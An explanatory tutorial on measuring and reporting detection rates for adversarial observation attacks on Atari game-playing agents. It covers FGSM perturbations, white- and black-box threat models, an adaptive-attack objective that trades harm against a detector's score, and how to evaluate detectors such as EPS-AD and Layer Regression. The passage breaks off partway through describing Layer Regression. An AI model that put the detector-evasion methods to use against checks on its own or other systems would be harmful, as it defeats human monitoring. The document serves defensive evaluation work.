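# Detection rates for adversarial attacks on Atari agents: how to measure and interpret them

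## Attacks on game-playing agents and detectors that look for them

An adversarial attack on a game-playing agent alters the images the agent receives to make it play badly. A detector is a program that examines those images, or the agent's response to them, and flags the suspicious ones. Its detection rate is the share of altered images that it flags. Much of this research uses Atari 2600 games, and papers often cite a low detection rate as evidence that an attack is stealthy. The strength of that evidence depends on how the agent observes the game, how large a change the attacker may make and what the attacker knows.

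### How an Atari agent works

The standard recipe for Atari agents comes from *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015), which trained a single network design on 49 games. The raw screen measures 210 by 160 pixels and refreshes 60 times a second. The recipe takes the maximum of each pixel over two successive frames, because some Atari objects appear only in every other frame. It then converts the result to grey, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the last four such images. This stack is the observation, which is all the agent receives at each decision. It contains 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A single image would not be enough, because a still picture of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving. The agent repeats each action for four frames, so it makes about fifteen decisions a second.

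The observation passes through three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the images to pick out local patterns (32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, then 64 of 4 by 4, then 64 of 3 by 3). A layer of 512 units follows, then an output layer with one output for each action the game allows. This design is called a deep Q-network (DQN), and each output is a Q-value, an estimate of the reward still to come if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Other training methods, such as A3C, TRPO and PPO, train networks that output a probability for each action instead. Both kinds of trained network are policies, rules that map observations to actions. A policy under attack is called the victim policy.

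The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the 2015 network as its Atari example. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead attacked a smaller network with two convolutional layers (16 and 32 filters) and 256 units, the design used by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The difference matters for any detector that reads the network's inner layers, because the smaller network has fewer of them.

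The reward at each step is the change in the game score, and the return is the total reward over an episode, which is one full game. Researchers discount later rewards during training, by a factor of 0.99 per step in the 2015 recipe, but attack papers mostly report the undiscounted score. In Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball past an opponent. It gets +1 for each point it wins and −1 for each it loses, and the game ends when one side reaches 21, so the return ranges from −21 to 21.

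Mnih and colleagues plotted their agent's Q-values during one Pong rally. While the ball was approaching the paddle, every action had a value of around 0.7. A moment later, when the paddle had to move up to meet the ball, "up" kept its high value and "down" fell to −0.9, because moving down would have lost the point.

### One Pong frame under attack

An observation attack changes the observations that the agent's network receives from the game, without altering the game or the network. Such attacks are among the most heavily studied in the field, according to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (Tretschk, Oh and Fritz, 2018) mentions hacked sensors and physical changes to the environment as ways to carry them out. In an Atari experiment, the researcher adds numbers directly to the observation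 array. If $o$ is the observation and $\delta$ is the perturbation the attacker adds, the network receives $o + \delta$. In Pong, for example, the agent moves its paddle in response to this altered observation, but the perturbation doesn't change the ball's actual position.

Suppose the ball in Pong is heading for a spot above the paddle, and the agent's Q-values are 0.70 for "up" and 0.62 for "stay" (invented numbers, but of a realistic size). A perturbation that lowers the first by 0.05 and raises the second by 0.05 makes "stay" the larger, so the paddle stands still for four frames. If the attacker does the same at the next few decisions, the ball goes past and the return drops by a point. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), the first paper to attack trained agents this way, shows a real case in which a DQN agent chose a good action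 on the original Pong observation but missed the ball on the perturbed one.

The attacker has to keep $\delta$ small, and "small" needs a measure. Three norms are in common use:

- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

The perturbation budget, usually written $\epsilon$, is the largest value the perturbation's norm may take. A budget means little without its norm. Changing each of the 28,224 input values by 0.01 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.01, an L2 norm of 1.68 (the square root of 28,224 is 168) and an L1 norm of 282. He and colleagues set an L2 budget of 1.5. On pixels that run from 0 to 1, an attacker could use that budget to change every pixel by about 0.009, roughly two grey levels out of 255, or use nearly all of it to turn two pixels from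 black to white. In one of the L1 attacks by Huang and colleagues, the optimal perturbation was a fake ball below the real one.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for image classifiers, is the simplest way to find a harmful $\delta$ within an L-infinity budget:

$$\delta = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_o J(\theta, o, y)\big)$$

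Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for its output, a probability for each action. The loss $J$ is the cross-entropy between $y$ and a distribution that puts all its probability on the action the network already prefers, so raising $J$ makes that action less likely. The gradient $\nabla_o J$ gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every pixel by exactly $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. A DQN's policy picks the action with the largest Q-value, so a tiny change to a pixel nearly always leaves the chosen action unchanged, and the gradient is zero. Huang and colleagues therefore turn the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, but only to compute the attack.

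Changing each pixel by two or three grey levels can do damage because the small effects add up. If the output were a linear function of the pixels with weights $w_i$, the FGSM perturbation would shift it by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, because every pixel's change would move the output in the same direction. With weights of equal size $m$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the shift would be 282$m$. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the output by only about 1.7$m$, because the effects of different pixels would mostly cancel. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow et al. argued that they are close enough for this reasoning to hold.

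Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, found FGSM orders of magnitude more effective than random noise. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, found that random noise caused no significant drop in return, while FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.01$ lowered a Pong DQN's return from 21, where it wins every point, to −21, where it loses every point. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same drop for a PPO agent under PGD, which takes several gradient steps instead of the single step FGSM takes.

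Huang and colleagues found that $\epsilon = 0.001$ often cut the return by half or more. This perturbation is only a quarter of one grey level, so converting the observation to an 8-bit image removes it. The attack therefore works only if the attacker can write to the decimal array that goes into the network, and a detector that reads the 8-bit image cannot find it. Each new observation drops the oldest image from the stack and adds a new one, so consecutive observations share three images. FGSM computes a new perturbation for the whole stack each time, so the attacker must also be able to rewrite images already stored in the agent's memory, as Tekgul and colleagues point out.

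### What the attacker knows

To compute the gradient that FGSM uses, an attacker needs white-box access to the victim policy, meaning its architecture and weights. An attacker with only black-box access, who has neither, typically trains a substitute policy on the same game and computes the perturbation on that, hoping it also works against the victim.

How well a black-box attack transfers varies a great deal. In the Pong experiments of He and colleagues, a DQN agent scored 19.83 with no attack, −20.31 under white-box FGSM and 18.38 under black-box FGSM, so the black-box attack barely lowered its score. Huang and colleagues had more success. In most games, their perturbations significantly reduced the agent's performance even when the substitute had been trained with a different algorithm. This may be partly because their substitutes shared the victim's architecture, while those of He and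 colleagues did not.

"Black-box" attacks also vary widely in what the attacker is assumed to know and be able to do. In Huang and colleagues' version, the attacker knows the game and, in one variant, the training algorithm and architecture too. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) assumes an attacker who has only recordings of the task done safely and may not query the victim beyond its normal operation.

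Whether the attacker knows the detector is a separate question. A detector-blind attack makes no use of any knowledge of the detector. An adaptive attack starts from the detector it has to pass, for instance by choosing $\delta$ to maximise

$$J(\theta, o+\delta, y) - \lambda\, s(o+\delta),$$

where $s$ is the number the detector gives an observation, higher meaning more suspicious, and $\lambda$ sets how much harm the attacker will give up to keep that number low. Access to the policy settles nothing here. Plain FGSM has full white-box access and is still detector-blind, since its formula has no term for a detector.

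Papers often specify what the attacker knows about the policy but not what it knows about the detector. The threat model of He and colleagues, for example, details the attacker's knowledge of the victim's structure, parameters and training in both white-box and black-box cases, but leaves out detectors. A reader who sees "white-box" beside a detection rate could easily assume that the attacker also knew the detector, when the label covers only the policy.

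### What a detector does

A detector computes a single number, the detector score, for each observation and flags the observation if the score is above a threshold.

Visual Foresight is a defence for game-playing agents that Tekgul and colleagues rebuilt for their own tests. It predicts the current image from the previous three images and the agent's actions. Its score is the difference in Q-values between the action that fits the prediction and the action the agent chose on the image it received. Tekgul and colleagues set the threshold at 0.01, so the defence would flag an observation with a score of 0.03 but not one with a score of 0.004.

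A lower detector threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean observations, because some moments in ordinary play look unusual too. The detection rate therefore depends on the attack, the detector and the chosen threshold.

### Four meanings of "stealthy"

The word "stealthy" does at least four jobs in this literature.

The usual reason for a small budget is that a person would not notice the change. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual of a widely used attack library, states that a larger $\epsilon$ fools the model more often but is easier for a human to spot. However, norms only approximate what people can see, and few of these papers tested the images on people.

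An attacker can also perturb only some of the frames. Kos and Song tried perturbing every tenth frame and, separately, perturbing only when the agent's value estimate was above a threshold, to target the moments that mattered. Attacking less often does not by itself lower the detection rate, because the rate counts only perturbed observations.

A more demanding sense requires attacked observations to be statistically close to those of normal play. *CIVA* (2026) describes an attack of this type, which is penalized for departing from a prediction of the clean observation. Such closeness, if an attacker could achieve it, would be a stronger guarantee than any test result because it would limit every detector. For any detector and threshold, the detection rate can exceed the share of clean observations flagged by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions (the largest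 gap between the probabilities they give to any one event). If the distributions are identical, no detector can do better than guessing. In practice, though, such penalties measure the distance between two images, and a small distance between images does not guarantee a small distance between distributions.

Finally, "stealthy" can mean that a given detector missed the attack. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) reports two measures of stealthiness: the L-infinity size of the perturbation, and the F1 score of a detector that watches for abnormal actions, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The first relates to whether a person would notice the perturbation and the second to whether a detector would, and an attack can do well on one and badly on the other. Tekgul and colleagues likewise treat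 the two as one problem, keeping the norm small to evade both human observers and "specific anomaly detection mechanisms".

The detection rate measures only how well an attack evades detectors. The low rate that He and colleagues take as a sign of better stealthiness supports that conclusion only for the two detectors they ran, at the thresholds they used. It doesn't measure whether a person would notice the attack or whether the perturbed game resembles normal play.

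## What the detection rate counts and what must be reported with it

He and colleagues calculated each detection rate by running a detector on 1,000 adversarial observations from one attack and dividing the number it flagged, $n$, by the number tested, $m$:

$$r = \frac{n}{m}$$

A detector that flags 450 of the 1,000 has a detection rate of 0.45.

Some perturbations fail to change the agent's action, and the detection rate depends on whether $m$ includes them. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 perturbations change the action, and the detector flags 400 of those and 50 of the 400 that don't. The detection rate is 0.45 over all 1,000 but 0.67 over the 600 that change the action. In practice, a detector can flag successful and failed attacks at very different rates. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors that look for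 language-model agents acting on an attacker's planted instructions. One detector flagged 77% of the successful attacks and 22% of the failed ones.

### The four outcomes

Each observation is either attacked or clean, and the detector either flags it or lets it pass, which gives four outcomes:

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked observation | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
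| Clean observation | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Here $n$ is TP and $m$ is TP + FN, so the detection rate is the true positive rate at whatever threshold the detector used. Many papers call it recall. Two more rates come from the same table:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

The false positive rate is the share of clean observations that the detector flags, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

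The detection rate uses only the top row of the table, which covers the attacked observations. A detector that flags 450 of 1,000 attacked observations and also 450 of 1,000 clean ones does no better than a program that ignores the images and flags 45% of them at random. A detector that flags 450 of the attacked observations but only 10 of the clean ones has found a real trace of the attack in nearly half the cases. Both detectors have a detection rate of 0.45, but the attack has evaded the first completely (or that detector never worked at all) and the second only about half the time.

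Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested one kind of detector on small colour photographs. It reached a detection rate of 70% only by also flagging 40% of the clean images.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a detector's scores on clean observations follow a normal distribution with mean 0, its scores on attacked observations follow one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. To get a false positive rate of 5%, the researcher sets the threshold at 1.64, because 5% of the clean scores lie above that value. The threshold is then 0.36 below the mean of the attacked scores, and 64% of them exceed it. Other thresholds give other rates:

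| False positive rate | Threshold | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.14 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.37 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.76 |

Every row uses the same attack and the same detector, but a researcher could quote a detection rate of 0.14 to make the attack look stealthy or 0.76 to make the detector look good.

AUROC avoids the choice of threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls from its highest value to its lowest. It also has a simpler meaning, which *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) writes out as a formula for faulty and healthy machines. With attacked observations $a_i$, clean observations $c_j$ and detector score $s$, it becomes

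$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_a n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_a}\sum_{j=1}^{n_c} \mathbf{1}\big[s(a_i) > s(c_j)\big]$$

The sum counts the pairs of one attacked and one clean observation in which the attacked one scores higher. Ties usually count as half. In the example above, the difference between an attacked score and a clean score is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so it is positive with probability 0.92. The AUROC is therefore 0.92 in every row of the table.

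The same model shows how little a detection rate of 0.45 reveals on its own. Moving the two distributions closer together or further apart makes the detector worse or better, yet some threshold always produces 0.45:

| Gap between the mean scores | AUROC | False positive rate when $r$ = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 45% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.09% |

AUROC is not enough by itself either, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Suppose every attacked observation scores higher than 95% of the clean ones but lower than the remaining 5%. The AUROC is 0.95, but the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate is zero, because the threshold sits among the top clean scores, above every attack. If the clean and attacked scores were normally distributed with the same AUROC, the detection rate at that false positive rate would be 0.50.

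*Beyond AUROC* (2026) found this behavior in real detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a language model's safety training. Some attack families had a high AUROC but a low detection rate at the chosen false positive rate, and for several of them the normal model would have predicted substantially more detections. For some families, the detection rate also changed sharply over a narrow range of false positive rates, so a small shift in the threshold could greatly change the reported detection rate.

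### Setting the threshold on clean play

A threshold is a number on the detector's own scale, so readers cannot infer the false positive rate from it. For example, Tekgul and colleagues used a threshold of 0.01 for Visual Foresight, but how often ordinary play exceeds it depends on the game and the policy. False positive rates can also differ widely between detectors that share a default threshold. *REALIS* (2026), a test of detectors for AI-generated images, ran all of them at the default of 0.5. Three flagged under 1% of the real photographs, while one flagged 41–43% and another 52–59%.

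The better method is to run the agent without an attack, record the detector's scores and pick the threshold that gives the desired false positive rate. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023) did this on Atari in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*. They measured the mean and standard deviation of their detector's statistic over a clean run, then flagged any observation more than $t$ standard deviations from the mean, with $t$ chosen to give a false positive rate of 1%. At that setting, their main detector caught 85% of the observations perturbed by one optimisation-based attack in Pong. Readers can compare this with the 1% that random flagging would catch at the same false positive rate.

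Two detectors are comparable only if the same rule sets both thresholds. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for detecting abnormal conditions in reinforcement learning, sets most thresholds at a high percentile of the clean scores but one at the highest clean score observed. Using the highest score produces fewer false alarms but more missed detections. The paper therefore also recommends reporting the false positive rate at a fixed true positive rate. In the normal example, catching 95% of attacks would mean flagging 36% of clean observations.

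The clean run needs to be long. With 1,000 clean observations, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends on about ten scores, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. In the normal example, that uncertainty alone could put the detection rate anywhere from 0.26 to 0.44. Even a detector that raises no false alarms in a test has an uncertain false positive rate. One that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged none of 825 harmless samples, which puts an upper bound of 0.4% on its false positive rate.

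The choice of clean observations also matters. In an Atari experiment, every attacked observation $o + \delta$ has a clean original $o$ from the same moment of the same game, and comparing the two isolates the effect of the perturbation. Using ordinary play as the comparison adds a second difference, because an agent under attack ends up in unfamiliar positions. For example, a detector could flag an attacked Pong observation only because the agent is losing 15–0 in a game it normally wins, and this would still count as detecting the perturbation.

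Mittag and colleagues found a version of this problem in LunarLander, a simulated landing task. Disturbances always began a third of the way through the episode, and one detector's scores differed between early and late steps even without a disturbance. Its AUROC was high when the comparison mixed early and late steps, but fell to 0.54, close to chance, when they compared disturbed steps only with clean steps from the same point in the episode. Ordinary games are still needed to measure how many false alarms a detector would raise in use, so a careful test reports the false positive rate both on ordinary games and on clean observations matched to the attacked ones.

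### When attacks are rare

Precision depends on how common attacks are, and the detection rate and false positive rate do not. If a share $p$ of observations is under attack, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

If 1% of 10,000 observations are attacked, a detector with a detection rate of 0.45 and a false positive rate of 0.05 flags 45 of the 100 attacked observations and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. About 8% of its alarms (45 of 540) are real. In a test set that is half attacked and half clean, 90% of the same detector's alarms would be real. If the attacker perturbs every tenth observation, as Kos and Song did in one of their experiments, 50% of the alarms would be real.

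When attacks are rare, lowering the false positive rate can improve precision more than raising the detection rate. If 1% of observations are attacked, a detector that catches every attack but keeps a false positive rate of 0.05 has a precision of only 17%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.001 and leaving the detection rate at 0.45 would raise precision to 82%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about computer networks and concluded that the false alarm rate limits the performance of an intrusion detector. An Atari agent makes about 900 decisions a minute, so a false positive rate of 0.05 means about 45 false alarms a minute, and a rate of 0.01 means about nine.

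In eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied the share. One of their own detectors had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alarms for each real one. Precision also depended on the type of harmless sample. It was 0.117 when these samples were all ordinary and 0.039 when they were all chosen to look suspicious. In Atari, explosions, new levels and lost lives might also cause false alarms, so a clean set without them would probably make a detector look better than it is.

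The 1% base rate in this example assumes an attacker who perturbs only occasional observations. Many Atari attacks perturb every observation in a game. For those attacks, the relevant base rate is the share of games under attack, with the evidence pooled over many observations.

### Sampling error and correlated observations

A detection rate from 1,000 observations is an estimate, and another 1,000 would give a slightly different one. If the observations are independent, the usual 95% interval is

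$$r \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{m}}$$

For $r$ = 0.45 and $m$ = 1,000 this gives 0.45 ± 0.03. The difference between two such rates is more uncertain than either rate. He and colleagues report rates of 0.43 and 0.45 for two attacks on Pong. The difference is 0.02 ± 0.04, so we cannot tell from these figures which attack the detector catches more often. Each attack would need about 4,700 independent observations for the interval around a difference of 0.02 to exclude zero.

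A paired test can reduce the margin of error. If both attacks start from the same 1,000 clean observations, the researcher can look only at the cases where the detector flagged one attack and missed the other. If there are 100 such cases, split 60 to 40, the difference in detection rates is still 0.02, but its margin of error shrinks to just under 0.02. The test requires the detector's verdict on each observation, which a table of rates does not contain. It also requires both attacks to work on stored observations, because in live play the two games diverge as soon as one attack changes an action.

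The larger problem is that Atari observations are not independent. Consecutive observations share three of their four images, and a whole episode may be easy or hard for a detector because of where the game happened to go. The standard correction is the design effect, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to test prompts written from shared templates. For episodes of $b$ observations each, it is

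$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (b-1)\rho, \qquad m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{\text{DEFF}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the detector's verdicts on two observations from the same episode, and $m_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent observations that would carry the same information.

Suppose the 1,000 observations come from 10 episodes of 100, and take $\rho$ = 0.1 as an illustration. The design effect is 10.9 and the effective sample is about 92. The interval widens from ±0.03 to ±0.10, so a measured rate of 0.45 is compatible with rates from 0.35 to 0.55. Taking more observations from the same ten episodes barely helps, because the effective sample can never exceed 10/0.1 = 100. Spreading the same 1,000 observations over 100 episodes, ten from each, would raise it to 526 and narrow the interval to ±0.04. The formula is an approximation because it treats any two observations in an episode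 as equally correlated, although neighbouring observations are surely more alike than observations a minute apart.

Resampling by episode avoids having to guess $\rho$. The method is the cluster bootstrap, which *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* sets out for repeated diagnostic tests on pigs. With episodes in place of pigs, it works as follows:

1. Draw as many episodes as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
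2. Keep every observation from each drawn episode and compute the detection rate.
3. Repeat 1,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

Suppose ten episodes each contain 100 attacked observations, and a detector flags 20, 30, 35, 40, 45, 45, 50, 55, 60 and 70 of them. The overall rate is 0.45. Resampling single observations gives an interval of about 0.42 to 0.48, while resampling whole episodes gives about 0.36 to 0.54. To include the uncertainty in the threshold, the researcher also resamples the clean episodes and recomputes the threshold each time. With only ten episodes, even the interval from resampling episodes will tend to be somewhat too narrow.

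Clustered standard errors serve a similar purpose but are calculated with a formula. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends them for groups of related test questions. The clustered standard error matches the ordinary one if verdicts within an episode are unrelated, and it counts each episode as a single observation if all verdicts within an episode agree.

The correction is often substantial on real data. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, resampling whole patients instead of single records widened the intervals by a median factor of 1.5 to 1.7, depending on the dataset. For one diagnosis, the 21 positive records came from four patients, and the AUROC of 0.71 had an interval from 0.43 to 0.99. Mittag and colleagues already resample whole episodes in reinforcement learning.

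None of these intervals covers variation in the detector itself. Some detectors compare each input with a random sample of reference examples, so their results can change with the sample. For one attack family in *Beyond AUROC*, the detection rate ranged from 0 to 1 across reference samples while the overall AUROC stayed fairly stable. A test of such a detector should repeat the whole procedure with several reference samples.

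### The 1% convention and the minimum to report

Carlini and Wagner recommended in 2017 that anyone proposing a detector report both its true and false positive rates. To make results comparable, they suggested giving at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, and preferably a full ROC curve. They argued that accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, leaves out too much information. For example, a detector that catches 20% of attacks with no false alarms could be very useful, while one that catches 90% of attacks but flags 70% of clean images is close to worthless. Both have an accuracy of 60% on a test set where half the images are attacked.

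The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, has a similar weakness. On the same half-attacked test set, a program that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67, while a detector with a detection rate of 0.45 and a false positive rate of 1% has an F1 of 0.62. In *REALIS*, the detector with the second-highest F1 flagged 59% of the real photographs in the hardest test set.

Their advice was for people who build detectors, but it also applies to people who use detectors to show that an attack is stealthy. If anything, it matters more for the second group, because a badly set threshold makes the detector look weak and their attack look strong. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also asks for a ROC curve for any defence that rejects inputs, because such a defence can reject clean inputs too.

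The 1% false-alarm rate is a convention still in use. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) emphasizes detection at 1% because false alarms on authentic media can do serious harm. *WaveDetect* (2026), which detects machine-written text, uses a stricter 0.1%. For an agent that makes fifteen decisions a second, 0.1% is arguably more realistic, but measuring detection at that rate takes far more clean play, because with 1,000 clean observations the threshold would depend on the single highest score.

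A detection rate for an Atari attack should come with at least the following:

- the counts $n$ and $m$, and whether $m$ includes perturbations that did not change the action;
- the false positive rate at the same threshold, with the number and source of the clean observations;
- the rule that set the threshold, and the data it used;
- the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, if the main threshold is a different one;
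- the AUROC, or better, the ROC curve;
- the number of episodes, and a 95% interval from resampling them;
- the share of observations under attack, wherever the paper quotes precision, accuracy or F1.

Most of this fits in a sentence or two. For the detector in the normal example, with the threshold set on separate clean games, the report might read: "The detector flagged 370 of 1,000 perturbed observations from 10 episodes (0.37, 95% interval 0.27 to 0.47) and 1% of 20,000 clean observations from 200 unattacked games. AUROC was 0.92."

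## How two image detectors score a frame, and how to check them on Atari

He et al. measured their detection rates with EPS-AD and Layer Regression, two detectors that other researchers had developed for image classifiers (networks that name the object in a picture). EPS-AD uses only the image, while Layer Regression uses how the network under attack processes the image. Both separate attacked photographs from clean ones almost perfectly, but Atari screens differ from photographs, and an Atari agent's network is much smaller than a modern classifier. A low detection rate on Atari could therefore mean either that the attack is stealthy or that the detector doesn't work there.

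### EPS-AD

*Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced EPS-AD, which relies on a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove random noise from images. Given a noisy image, the model estimates the noise in it. Dividing that estimate by the noise level and flipping its sign gives the gradient of the log density, an array the same size as the image. The sign of each entry shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel would make the image more typical of clean ones. Diffusion researchers call this gradient the "score", but this section uses "density gradient" to avoid confusion with the detector score.

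EPS-AD takes four steps to score a test image $y$:

1. Add random noise at levels $t = 1, \dots, T$. Each noisy copy is $y_t = \gamma_t y + \sigma_t z$, where $z$ is standard normal noise and $\gamma_t^2 + \sigma_t^2 = 1$, so a higher level has more noise and less image.
2. Use the diffusion model to estimate the density gradient at each noisy copy.
3. Average the gradients over the levels. With $p_t$ as the density of clean images after noise of level $t$, the average is
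$$S(y) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim U(0,T)}\big[\nabla \log p_t(y_t)\big]$$
4. Do the same for $n$ clean reference images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and measure how far $S(y)$ lies from their averages.

Zhang and colleagues call $S$ the expected perturbation score, which gives the method its name. They measure the distance in the last step by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a general way to compare two sets of samples. Here one set has a single member:

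$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k\big(S(x_i), S(x_j)\big) - \frac{2}{n}\sum_i k\big(S(x_i), S(y)\big) + k\big(S(y), S(y)\big)$$

The kernel $k$ measures similarity. The simplest choice is the Gaussian kernel $k(a,b) = \exp(-\|a-b\|^2/2h^2)$, which equals 1 when $a$ and $b$ are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width $h$. The first term is the same for every test image and the last is always 1, so only the middle term varies between images. The detector score is high when $S(y)$ resembles few of the clean averages.

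### What the averaging does

Zhang and colleagues justify the average with a simplified model in which the pixels of a clean image are independent and normally distributed with variance $\sigma_x^2$. At noise level $t$, a pixel has variance $v_t = \gamma_t^2\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_t^2$, and each entry of a clean image's density gradient has mean 0 and variance $1/v_t$. If an attacker adds $\delta$ to the image, the mean moves to about $-\delta/v_t$ and the variance stays the same. Noise makes $v_t$ larger and the shift smaller, so a detector that uses the gradient at a single level depends heavily on the choice of level, and averaging over many levels reduces that dependence.

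Their experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, support this. The table gives the AUROC for detecting a version of FGSM with an L2 budget. The single-level column uses only the gradient's length at level $t$, and the other two average over all levels up to $T$.

| $t$ or $T$ | Length, single level | Length of the average | Full EPS-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
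| 20 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

Using a single noise level works best at 20 and gets much worse on either side, while using the average hardly changes the result between 50 and 100. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) also found that the gradient's length at a single level was too sensitive to the noise level to separate clean and attacked images fully. However, the best single level (0.88) beats the length of the average (0.82). The increase to 1.00 comes from the comparison with clean images in step 4.

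The simplified model shows why the gradient's length is a weak signal. Suppose an Atari observation has 28,224 values, clean pixels have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the attacker changes every pixel by 0.01. At low noise levels, the attack shifts the gradient's squared length by only 0.19 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of about 0.55. A detector given the direction of the perturbation could measure a shift of 6.7 standard deviations and would almost never miss the attack.

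A plain Gaussian kernel cannot supply that direction in this model, because the clean averages spread equally in all directions around zero and their expected similarity to $S(y)$ therefore depends only on the length of $S(y)$. Zhang and colleagues instead use a "deep" kernel, which passes the averages through a neural network before comparing them. They train this network on 10,000 clean images and 20,000 attacked ones, half made with FGSM and half with its L2 version, all with a budget of 1/255. On ImageNet at that budget, the length of the average gives an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.69 across twelve attacks, compared with 0.95 to 1.00 for full EPS-AD.

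EPS-AD is therefore trained partly on attacked images, although only on the weakest examples of a simple kind of attack. In their later comparison, Mumcu and Yilmaz describe it as training on natural images alone, which is true of its diffusion model but not of its kernel.

The simplified model also predicts that the lowest noise levels work best, because the attack stands out most there. But in the table, full EPS-AD does worst when it averages over only the lowest levels (0.57 at $T$ = 5), so anyone who applies EPS-AD to new images has to find $T$ by experiment.

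### Layer Regression

Mumcu and Yilmaz (2025), in *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data*, start from the aim that most attacks share, which is to make a small change to the input and cause a large change in the output. If $a_i(x)$ is the output of layer $i$ in a network of $n$ layers, $x$ is a clean image and $x'$ is its attacked version, they conjecture that

$$\|a_1(x') - a_1(x)\|_\infty < \|a_n(x') - a_n(x)\|_\infty$$

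*Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2024), an earlier version of the work, presented this inequality as a theorem. It is better called a conjecture, because it depends on the scale of each layer. In a network whose units replace negative values with zero, multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten would leave the output unchanged but make the left-hand side of the inequality ten times as large. Mumcu and Yilmaz's check on a 50-layer classifier avoids this problem by dividing each change by the size of the layer's outputs.

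Now suppose a function $f$ predicts the last layer from the first and hardly reacts to small changes. On an attacked image, its input has barely moved, so its prediction stays close to the clean answer. The real last layer has moved a long way, so the prediction error should be larger than on a clean image:

$$\|f(a_1(x')) - a_n(x')\|_\infty > \|f(a_1(x)) - a_n(x)\|_\infty$$

The function has to imitate the network well on clean images without copying its sensitivity to attacks. A perfect copy would have no error on any image, so it would detect nothing.

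Mumcu and Yilmaz make four approximations to turn this into a working detector:

1. They use a small neural network with two hidden layers, $m$, as the function.
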